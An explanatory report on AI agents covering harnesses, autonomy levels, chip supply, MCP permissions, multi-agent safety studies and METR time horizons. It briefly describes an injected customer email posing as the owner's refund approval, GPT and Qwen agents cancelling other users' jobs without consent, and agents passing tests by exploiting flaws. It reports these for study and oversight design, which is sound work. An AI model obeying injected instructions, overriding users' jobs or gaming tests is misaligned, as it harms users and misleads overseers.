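# The growing autonomy of AI agents and their dependence on computing power

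## AI agents, autonomy and computing power

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent works through a task in many steps. At each step it might open a file, run a program, send a message or change a record. It then takes in the result and continues until the task is done or it needs something from a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy statement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and tool use, unlike ordinary automation, which follows a fixed script.

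Developers sell agents for programming, research, customer support and general office work, and people are letting them run for longer with less supervision. Each step an agent takes uses time on specialised chips. These chips are scarce, and a handful of firms dominate key stages of their production. Hardware therefore partly determines how independently agents can act and how many can do so at once.

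### The parts of an agent

Suppose that, since its last update, a small online shop has been charging customers the full price even when they enter a discount code. The owner asks an agent to fix the fault.

The agent's language model only reads input and writes text. The harness is the software around the model that turns some of this text into action. The model asks for an action by writing a tool call, which is a request in a format that the harness recognises. When the model writes a tool call to open the checkout code, the harness opens the file and adds its contents to what the model reads next. Further tool calls might change a line of the code, run the shop's automatic tests and put the corrected version on the live site. The harness also enforces permissions, so it can refuse a tool call or hold it until the owner agrees.

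Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, formally defines the harness by four functions: it mediates between the model's output and outside action, maintains the state of the work between runs of the model, constrains which actions the model can select, and keeps memory, observations and means of recovery outside the model. Liu separates the harness from the environment the agent acts on, which here is the shop's code, database and payment system. Usage varies, however. Anthropic uses "harness" for the instructions and guardrails under which a model operates. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves the word for the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop, and puts the written instructions under "scaffolding". Liu's definition covers both uses and is more useful for questions of supervision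 because it includes permissions and approvals as well as the loop.

Models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that are often a short word or part of one. The context is all the tokens the model takes into account when it writes the next one. In the web shop example, it would hold the owner's request, descriptions of the available tools, the files the agent has opened and the results of its tests, so it tends to grow as the work goes on. As a result, agents read far more than they write. Manus, a company with an agent platform, reports roughly 100 tokens of input for each token of output, according to Liu.

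Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model. Repairing the checkout involves only inference, repeated at every step.

### Capability, autonomy and the power to act

Capability is what an agent can do. The usual test is to give the agent a task and check the result, which may differ from the agent's own account. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports booking a flight, where the test is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. For the shop, the test is whether the next customer with a discount code pays the lower price.

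An agent's capability depends on both its model and its harness, so any test of an agent tests both. Liu cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the problems in a programming test called HumanEval when it answered directly, and 95.1% when developers ran it in a loop that let it revise its work. With the loop, it outperformed the stronger GPT-4 answering without one. Both models are long out of date, and HumanEval consists of short, self-contained exercises, so the size of the gain is little evidence of how much a harness would help a present-day agent on a long task. But results still depend on the harness. A newer benchmark, WildClawBench, keeps the tasks and files the same and changes only the harness, and Liu reports that this can change the outcome of a task.

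Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person directing or approving its steps. A weak agent left running unattended can therefore have much more autonomy than a very capable agent whose owner has to confirm every tool call.

An agent's power to act is separate from its capability and its autonomy, and consists of the tools and credentials it holds. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) call this agency in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, and give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. Such an agent may run all day in the background of an application, doing many sums that nobody checks, so its autonomy is high but its agency is low. The reverse is true of an agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for its user's opinion. In the web shop, an agent that can read the code but not change it may find the fault but be unable to repair it, however capable the model or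 loose the supervision. If the agent also has the password to the payment system, its mistakes can cost money.

The separation is imperfect because tools add to capability as well as power. An agent that cannot run the shop's tests, for example, will probably repair fewer faults correctly. The separation is still useful because a person who wants to reduce the risk from an agent can do so in different ways, by using a weaker model, granting fewer credentials, or requiring more frequent approvals.

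### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", and they grade it by the role left to the user. To hold everything else fixed, they imagine one agent with one model, one set of tools and one computer that it shares with its user. They give it a single request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and describe how the work would go at each of five levels. The same method can be applied to the discount code.

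At level 1 the user is an operator. The shop's owner opens the checkout code and decides where to look. The agent explains a function when asked and suggests the rest of a line as the owner types. It may propose a repair, but makes it only when the owner tells it to.

At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares both the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and the owner edits it. The owner might then work on the pricing rules while the agent writes new tests. The owner can take over the agent's part at any moment, for example if it stops making progress.

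A level 3 agent takes the initiative, with the user as a consultant. It plans the repair and does the work, but stops to ask for knowledge or preferences that only the owner has, such as whether the discount should apply to delivery charges or just to the goods. The owner answers by message and can pause the agent or request changes, but may not be able to edit its work directly.

At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent chooses a repair itself and contacts the user only when something blocks it, such as a missing password, or when an action needs approval, such as putting new code on the live site. Unlike a level 3 agent, which asks how the discount should work, a level 4 agent picks a rule and asks the user to approve or reject it.

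At level 5 the user is an observer. After making the request, the owner contributes nothing more. The agent finds the fault, repairs it, tests the repair and puts it live, and if one route fails it tries another. The owner can read the log of its actions, but the only control is an emergency off-switch that stops everything.

Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of the last kind of agent may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because small errors can compound when nobody intervenes. The published version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* allows for two exceptions: a sealed environment, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world, and material so complex that a user's interventions would introduce new errors.

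### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues conclude from this exercise that autonomy is a design decision made by developers, not an automatic result of better models. The model, tools, environment and request are identical at all five levels, so the agent's capability does not force its developer to choose a particular level.

The argument is convincing for capable agents, since a developer can always make one less autonomous by requiring it to wait at certain points. Some commercial products already do this. Anthropic lets users of its Claude applications set each action to always allowed, subject to approval, or blocked, so an agent may read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. The argument is weaker for poor agents, because a developer can make one autonomous under the definition by removing every approval, but nobody will let it handle a checkout for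 long. Capability therefore limits how much autonomy is useful, although it does not determine how much an agent has. Competition may narrow the developer's choice further if customers prefer the agent that interrupts them least.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a user begins to help, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and then in more involved ways, until the agent reaches that rate. The amount of help determines the level. But an agent might fail the first round because its developer made it wait for approval or because it could not do the task, and the success rate alone does not distinguish between these causes. An evaluator would have to check the logs to find out which had happened. The procedure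 measures how much help an agent needs, which is useful to know but depends on both its design and its ability.

The levels also describe one agent on one task, and a good deal falls outside them.

The most obvious omission is the number of agents. An owner who approves the actions of a single level 4 agent can read each request. If a large retailer ran 40 of them and each asked for approval five times an hour, one person would face a request every 18 seconds, and the approvals would mean very little. Feng and colleagues raise the danger of "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question at level 4, but the level stays the same whether the user oversees one agent or 40. The user also does not have to be human. Under their definition, an agent that hands out work to other agents is the user of those agents. A subagent (an agent started by another agent to do part of its task) might therefore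 sit at level 1, directed at every step, without any person watching.

The levels also don't account for how long an agent works. A level 5 agent might spend three minutes on a discount code or three days rebuilding the whole shop. The second case is very different for the owner, because by the end everything else may be built on an early mistake.

Actions also differ in how easily they can be reversed. The owner can undo a change to a copy of the code in seconds, but a refund or an email to every customer is much harder to undo. Liu recommends that actions which change shared records should be reversible, and that a harness should be able to repeat them without duplicating their effects. Otherwise an agent that stops halfway through paying refunds and restarts may pay some customers twice. Osmani (2026), writing as an engineer in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, says that low autonomy limits risk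 and keeps work reversible, while high autonomy suits well-specified jobs, including those done by fleets of parallel agents. Osmani asks what level of autonomy each task deserves and what checking would make that level defensible. This seems a better guide for the shop's owner than setting a single level for the whole agent. The owner might reasonably leave the agent alone while it searches for the fault, but insist on approving the refunds.

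### From tokens to chips

Every step an agent takes, at any level of autonomy, requires a model to process input tokens and generate output tokens, and a chip has to do arithmetic for each token. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the model and on how much earlier work the system can reuse. An agent therefore cannot run without chips, whatever permissions its owner has granted.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a processor that the American firm Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, explains the conversion in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It divides a chip's theoretical maximum number of operations per second on 8-bit numbers by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as about two-thirds of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB200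 counts as about two and a half H100s. By this measure, OpenAI had the use of about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

H100-equivalents are a rough guide to how much agent work a set of chips can do, because they don't account for memory or the speed at which chips pass data to one another, both of which affect inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a listing of the group's research, reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Counting only H100-equivalents would have missed a large part of the growth in agent capacity.

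People control each stage of this supply. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that one company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes and memory that comes mainly from three suppliers. A chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, which someone has to supply. AI companies often run their models on machines that others own. According to Epoch AI, cloud providers own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The US government has also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times.

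Researchers still dispute how fast agents are becoming more autonomous. Capability scores cannot settle the question, because an agent may become able to finish longer tasks while its owner still approves every step. It is also unclear whether hardware limits the growth of autonomy. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, which looks like a shortage. However, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, and much of it lies outside the leading laboratories, which could therefore expand for a while by taking a larger share.

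If hardware does turn out to be the limit, people can affect how many agents run, because a data centre's owner can switch it off and a government can block a hardware sale. It is much less clear that these steps would control what a particular agent does inside a shop's payment system, since repairing a discount code takes very little computing power.

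## How an agent acts through connected software tools

Suppose the web shop's agent has repaired the discount code, and the owner now asks it to refund the customers who paid too much.

The model reads its context and writes a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its inputs. A call might request a refund of £6 on order 2041, for example. The harness checks that the tool exists, that the inputs have the right form, and that the call fits the owner's permissions before anything happens in the payment system.

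If the call goes ahead, the payment program returns a result, such as a confirmation number or an error message, and the harness adds it to the context. The model then processes the longer context and generates the next step. This might be a call to refund the next customer, a call to look up an order that did not match, or a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop. The model has no memory of its own between passes, so the context has to contain all the information about this particular task, and processing a long context takes chip time.

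### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, gives developers a common format for connecting agents to other programs. Without one, the developer of each harness would have to write a separate connector for the payment company, the email service and every other program an agent uses. MCP's main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to its July release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

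Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between hosts, clients and servers. A server is a program that offers tools for a particular service, such as the payment system. The host is the application the owner uses, and it contains the harness and a separate client for each server. The client requests a list of the server's tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs it accepts. The harness puts this list into the context so that the model can choose from it. The client then sends the model's calls to the server and returns the results. The full conversation stays with the host, so the payment server receives a request to refund order 2041 without the discussion that led to it.

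Since July 2026, MCP has had no sessions linking one request to the next. To keep track of something across requests, such as a shopping basket, the server returns an identifier that the model must include in later calls. A server can also pause a call to ask the user a question. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to ask users for confirmation before an agent runs a query that would delete data.

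The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves supervision largely to the host's developer. Its tools guide recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but the standard does not require any particular form of approval.

### How permissions pass between systems

The agent needs a credential to reach the payment system. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) adopts OAuth, an established standard that lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password. The owner signs in with the payment company and approves the request. The company then issues a credential called an access token, which the client attaches to every request. The token lists its permissions, called scopes, and works with only one server. A server must reject tokens issued for any other server and may not pass on the tokens it receives, which makes it harder for a compromised email server to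 reuse the agent's access elsewhere.

An agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs another permission. The server then refuses the call and identifies the missing permission, called a scope, and the client can request a new credential that combines the old scopes with the new one. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) connects this to tasks that continue long after the user's first sign-in. However, permissions can pile up over a long task unless somebody withdraws them. This authorization process is optional in MCP, and a server running on the owner's own computer normally uses whatever credentials it finds there.

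Scopes give only coarse control over what an agent does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that permission to read files does not specify the purpose of the reading, who may receive the contents or when the task ends. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that an agent needs separate authorisation at each boundary it crosses. Permission to read a customer's record, for example, does not include permission to send it to an outside translation service.

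An agent may mistake information it receives for authority to act. A customer's email claiming that the owner has approved a £500 refund enters the model's context alongside the owner's real instructions, and the model may try to issue the refund. A permission check outside the model can still stop the payment.

### A census of agent tools

Agents increasingly use tools that change things as well as tools that read them. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted public MCP tools while working at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates and servers with no stars from GitHub users, and used a language model to discard entries that were not working servers, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436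 tools.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending money. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time.

To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts from two public software registries. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, which are hard to govern through permissions. An owner can allow or block a refund tool, but an agent with a browser can reach the refund page and nearly everything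 else. Stein also counted 1,578 servers that could execute payments in February 2026, up from 47 in January 2025.

However, download counts are weak evidence of use because they record installations rather than the calls that follow. Stein treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so an agent that only reads data through a server full of action tools adds mostly to the action count. A programmer who sets up a new virtual machine every morning may add a download each time, while someone who switches on a ready-made connector in a chatbot adds none. The counts also omit companies' private tools. Software and IT tools made up 90% of the downloads but 80% of the uses that Smithery recorded, so the sample leans towards developers.

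The upward trend is probably real, since it is steep and also appears in companies' servers, but the 65% figure does not measure the share of agents' tool calls that change something. The trend also doesn't show that agents have become more autonomous, because a harness can require approval for every action.

### How errors add up

Small error rates compound when an agent makes many tool calls in a row. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nobody repairs a failure, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and any task of 69 or more steps is more likely to fail than succeed. At 99.9% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

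Testing and retrying make the agent more likely to complete the task. Suppose the agent tests every step and gets one retry whenever a test catches a failure. If the tests catch a share *c* of failures and never reject good work, each step's chance of success rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*cp*. Tests that catch half the failures raise success on the 100-step task from 37% to about 60%. Tests that catch 90% of failures raise it to about 90%, and perfect tests raise it to 99% while requiring only one repeated step on average.

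Testing only at the end is much less efficient. An agent that could restart the whole task twice would succeed about 75% of the time, but it might need 300 steps and would have to undo each failed attempt before restarting.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but often they are not. An agent that misunderstands the discount rule may get every refund wrong for the same reason. When errors cluster, more runs are error-free than the simple formula predicts, but retrying helps less because the agent repeats its mistake. A test the agent writes may contain the same misunderstanding.

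Tools can catch some errors. In MCP, if a call contains a date in the wrong format, for example, the server can return an error message, and the model can correct the call and try again. But if the model refunds £60 instead of £6, the server returns an ordinary confirmation because the call is correctly formatted.

### Subagents and messages

To start a subagent, the model writes a tool call that describes the task. The harness opens a second context with its own instructions and tools, and runs a second loop there. When the subagent finishes, its report typically returns to the first agent as the result of the tool call.

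Agents can also exchange messages while they work. In the harness that Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built for *Aligning AI Teams*, each agent has a queue of tasks and messages. A new item wakes an idle agent. The harness then adds the item to that agent's context and runs the loop until the model stops calling tools. The agents share no reasoning or chat history, so information passes between them only in messages and shared files. If the main agent doesn't mention that discounts exclude delivery charges, the subagent won't know unless it finds the rule in a file.

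Agents built by different companies can exchange messages, such as a request to postpone some work, through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) contrasts A2A with MCP, which connects an agent to the systems that hold data. Each agent using A2A has a card describing its abilities, but other agents can't see its memory or methods.

### Teams that work for one owner

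Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether a team of agents acts as safely as one agent running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both goals on the test data, so the agents had to choose which to favour. Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

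On average, the teams' programs caught fewer cases than a single agent's did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An owner therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

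The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of human bystanders. In the sepsis task, team members tended to stay within their own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers controlled for these three differences, the gap shrank to 4 points.

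This is fairly good evidence for the sepsis task, although a language model labelled the behaviour after the researchers had told it how each run ended. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where it held consistently only with Opus 4.7.

Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, and a coding agent acting as safety lead had authority to change any file. This combination brought the sepsis programs back to the single-agent range, and on the news task it closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6. The safety lead seems to have worked by restoring responsibility for the whole program, and the specification by making each agent more cautious. In tests on consulting proposals,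 an independent ethics lead raised the ethical scores of teams running Opus 4.1 above those of a single agent. All the agents were Claude models, so these remedies may work less well with other models.

### Teams that work for several owners

The members of those teams all had the same goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different user and had to share a scarce resource. Across 77 scenarios and up to five models, they compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that received every user's request. The percentages below are for Claude Opus 5. They give the share of the best achievable outcome, except for the rerun figures in the last row.

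| Shared resource | Coordinator | Separate agents able to message | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for researchers' AI jobs | 64% | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value; these teams beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight |
| Queue for adding code before a release | 92% | 81% | A lead, a stated priority order and an early decision to drop one change: 97% |
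| Fully booked clinic with urgent patients | 84.3% | 70.5% | Stricter booking instructions: 95.3% |
| Group meal order or travel booking | Met a particular user's request about twice as often as the team | See left | No checkout until the agent had read its messages: 73.1% of failed runs succeeded when rerun, against 45.5% without the rule |

In the budget test, no agent took charge of setting priorities, and many did nothing. As groups grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

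In the group orders, other agents almost always sent the user's request to the agent placing the order, but often too late. The request was in that agent's context at checkout only 47% to 67% of the time. Putting a lead in charge of checkout barely helped, because the lead could also order too early. More communication did not always improve results. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents scored 69.5% with direct messages and 81.0% without them, when they could still read shared patient notes.

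The coordinator has the advantage of seeing everyone's requests at once, which may not be possible in practice because rival firms might refuse to share theirs. The clinic result, however, makes the team look better than it should, because the coordinator worked without the stricter instructions. Most of the remedies also need someone with authority over the shared system, and separate owners may have no such person.

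### Why responsibility is harder to trace

Suppose a subagent refunds the wrong customers. The owner set the goal, the main agent turned it into a task, the subagent chose the orders, and the payment server carried out the calls. The server's log shows requests with a valid credential, but not the instructions behind them. Those instructions are in the subagent's log, which doesn't include the conversation that produced them. If the agents belong to different companies, there may be no single owner who can see the whole chain.

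MCP does not close this gap. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the protocol identifies the person who gave consent only as an account, with no link to a registered legal person. It also defines no audit trail across a chain of agents and no ready way to revoke authority along that chain. Revocation matters while work is under way because, as Zhou and Zhang note, a subagent can keep working after the agent that started it has changed its plan.

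*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that every handoff should preserve the link between the person or institution that gave the authority and whoever finally acts. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes doing this with a signed record of permissions that stays attached to the task. Each handoff can narrow the permissions but never widen them, so a subagent could not issue refunds if the main agent had no authority to issue them. The subagent could still make a poor choice within its permissions, such as refunding the wrong customer.

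Better records would also do little about the failures in the sepsis task. A coding agent that finished its own part had followed its instructions, even if nobody ran the whole program, and a log of actions doesn't record a test that no agent ran. An investigator can tell who should have run it only if someone assigned the job beforehand, as the manager did by naming a safety lead.

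## How long a task agents can finish alone

Errors add up over a long task, so the length of the tasks an agent can finish is a rough guide to how much work a person can hand over at once. METR, a research non-profit, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

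### How METR finds the 50% point

METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as quickly as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. If one person succeeded in one hour and another in four, the task would count as two hours long.

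METR then combines a model with a harness and runs the resulting agent six times on each task without human help, up to a limit on time and tokens. A program scores every run as a success or a failure. Staff look for runs where the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the test, and correct those scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for each model, which falls smoothly from high success on short tasks to low success on long ones:

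ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher *α*, while *β* sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so log₂ *t* equals *α*/*β*. The time horizon is therefore 2 to the power *α*/*β*.

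### Why the 80% point is much shorter

An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the task must be 1.39/*β* doublings shorter than one the agent finishes half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These differ by about two and a half doublings, so *β* is about 0.57, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%.

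GPT-5's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. If its only source of failure were the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 44 minutes. The real figure is lower because tasks that take people equally long are not equally hard for a model. Among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate reaches 80% only when tasks are short enough that it fails every time on just a few of them.

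Nguyen and Fithian found that using a single slope, *β*, for all models predicts results on unseen tasks better than using a separate one for each. If GPT-5's slope also applies to the newest models, a 27-hour horizon corresponds to about five hours at an 80% success rate. The five-hour figure is more relevant to a web shop owner who wants a repair to work the first time.

METR does not publish a 99% point. It would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

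### The November 2026 update

By spring 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its Time Horizon 1.1 suite would take a person eight hours or more. In May, METR warned that any time horizon estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released early in the year, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

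METR added harder tasks in its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some would take people far longer than those in the old suite. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

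People also fail at some of these tasks, so a model's 50% success rate is less poor than it sounds. METR bases its task lengths only on successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

Progress was less clear on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing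 evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, although an evaluation can apparently meet that bar without being useful to METR's own staff.

The gap probably comes from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check each answer immediately. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right, and experts may never agree.

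The 3.6-month doubling time is much shorter than the seven months METR originally found for 2019 to 2025, but it is not clear that progress sped up during 2026. When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The 3.6-month figure, about 110 days, falls between the two.

### From 27 hours to 270

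If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double about 3.3 times in a year. That is roughly tenfold growth, from 27 hours to around 270 by November 2027, or almost seven 40-hour weeks of work.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is a doubling every 4.2 months, which would give about 195 hours instead. A return to the old seven-month rate would give about 90 hours.

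Extrapolation has done fairly well so far. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest measured horizon would grow from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the forecast much too conservative, but November's 27 hours was close to it. The comparison is loose because of the new tasks, and one year is a short record.

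For the 270-hour forecast to come true, agents would have to become much more reliable. In the simplest model of compounding errors, an agent with a 27-hour horizon has about a 2.5% chance of an unrepaired, fatal error for each human-hour of work. At 270 hours, that chance would have to fall to about 0.26%. Better planning, better testing and fewer initial mistakes could help. But developers would have to keep finding improvements at the recent pace and have enough computing power to train and run the models.

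The relation between human time and difficulty would also have to hold for much longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that, on the old suite, tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder for models than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rose fairly steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody yet knows how much harder tasks get for models between 27 and 270 hours.

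METR may also struggle to measure a 270-hour horizon. Four attempts at one 270-hour task would take 1,080 hours of skilled work, more than half a working year for one person. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The task must also be one coherent piece of work. By METR's rule, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people or agents could share them. A real seven-week project often includes plenty of work that can be divided this way, so an agent, or a team of them, might finish some long projects well before any model has a 270-hour horizon.

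### What the hours leave out

The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 27-hour horizon may need only an afternoon for a task that takes a person 27 hours. How long agents run in practice also depends on the jobs people give them and how often they stop for approval.

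The horizons in hours are uncertain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the times recorded for humans, as large as the usual difference between one tester and another, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. For the new figure, that gives a range of roughly 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that stretches all the horizons equally doesn't affect their growth rate. But this reanalysis kept METR's tasks, and changing the tasks can change the doubling time. When METR changed its task mix in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the trend.

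Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar curve to nine existing benchmarks, several of them in other fields. METR found similar exponential growth in those fields but very different time horizons, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

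The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites the original paper's list of differences: a program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have a penalty for mistakes. Automatic scoring can also miss faults that a person would reject. METR's *Notes* reports that open-source maintainers would have turned down about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

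Finally, METR's testers begin with little or no knowledge of the project. A freelancer might need two hours to repair the web shop's discount code, but the programmer who wrote the checkout might need 15 minutes. METR would count this as a two-hour task. An owner who employs that programmer would save only 15 minutes of skilled work by handing it to an agent.

### Agents on real research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

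Fitting METR's curve through the middle of these two ranges puts the 50% point at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The calculation is crude because there are so few data points, but it implies a doubling about every five months. Agents at OpenAI were therefore improving quickly, so it is hard to accept Witkin's view that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing of substance. However, the October figure was about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours.

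In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a wider gap at 80% success. At that success rate, agents handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while the horizons projected from general benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also calculates that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than those projections.

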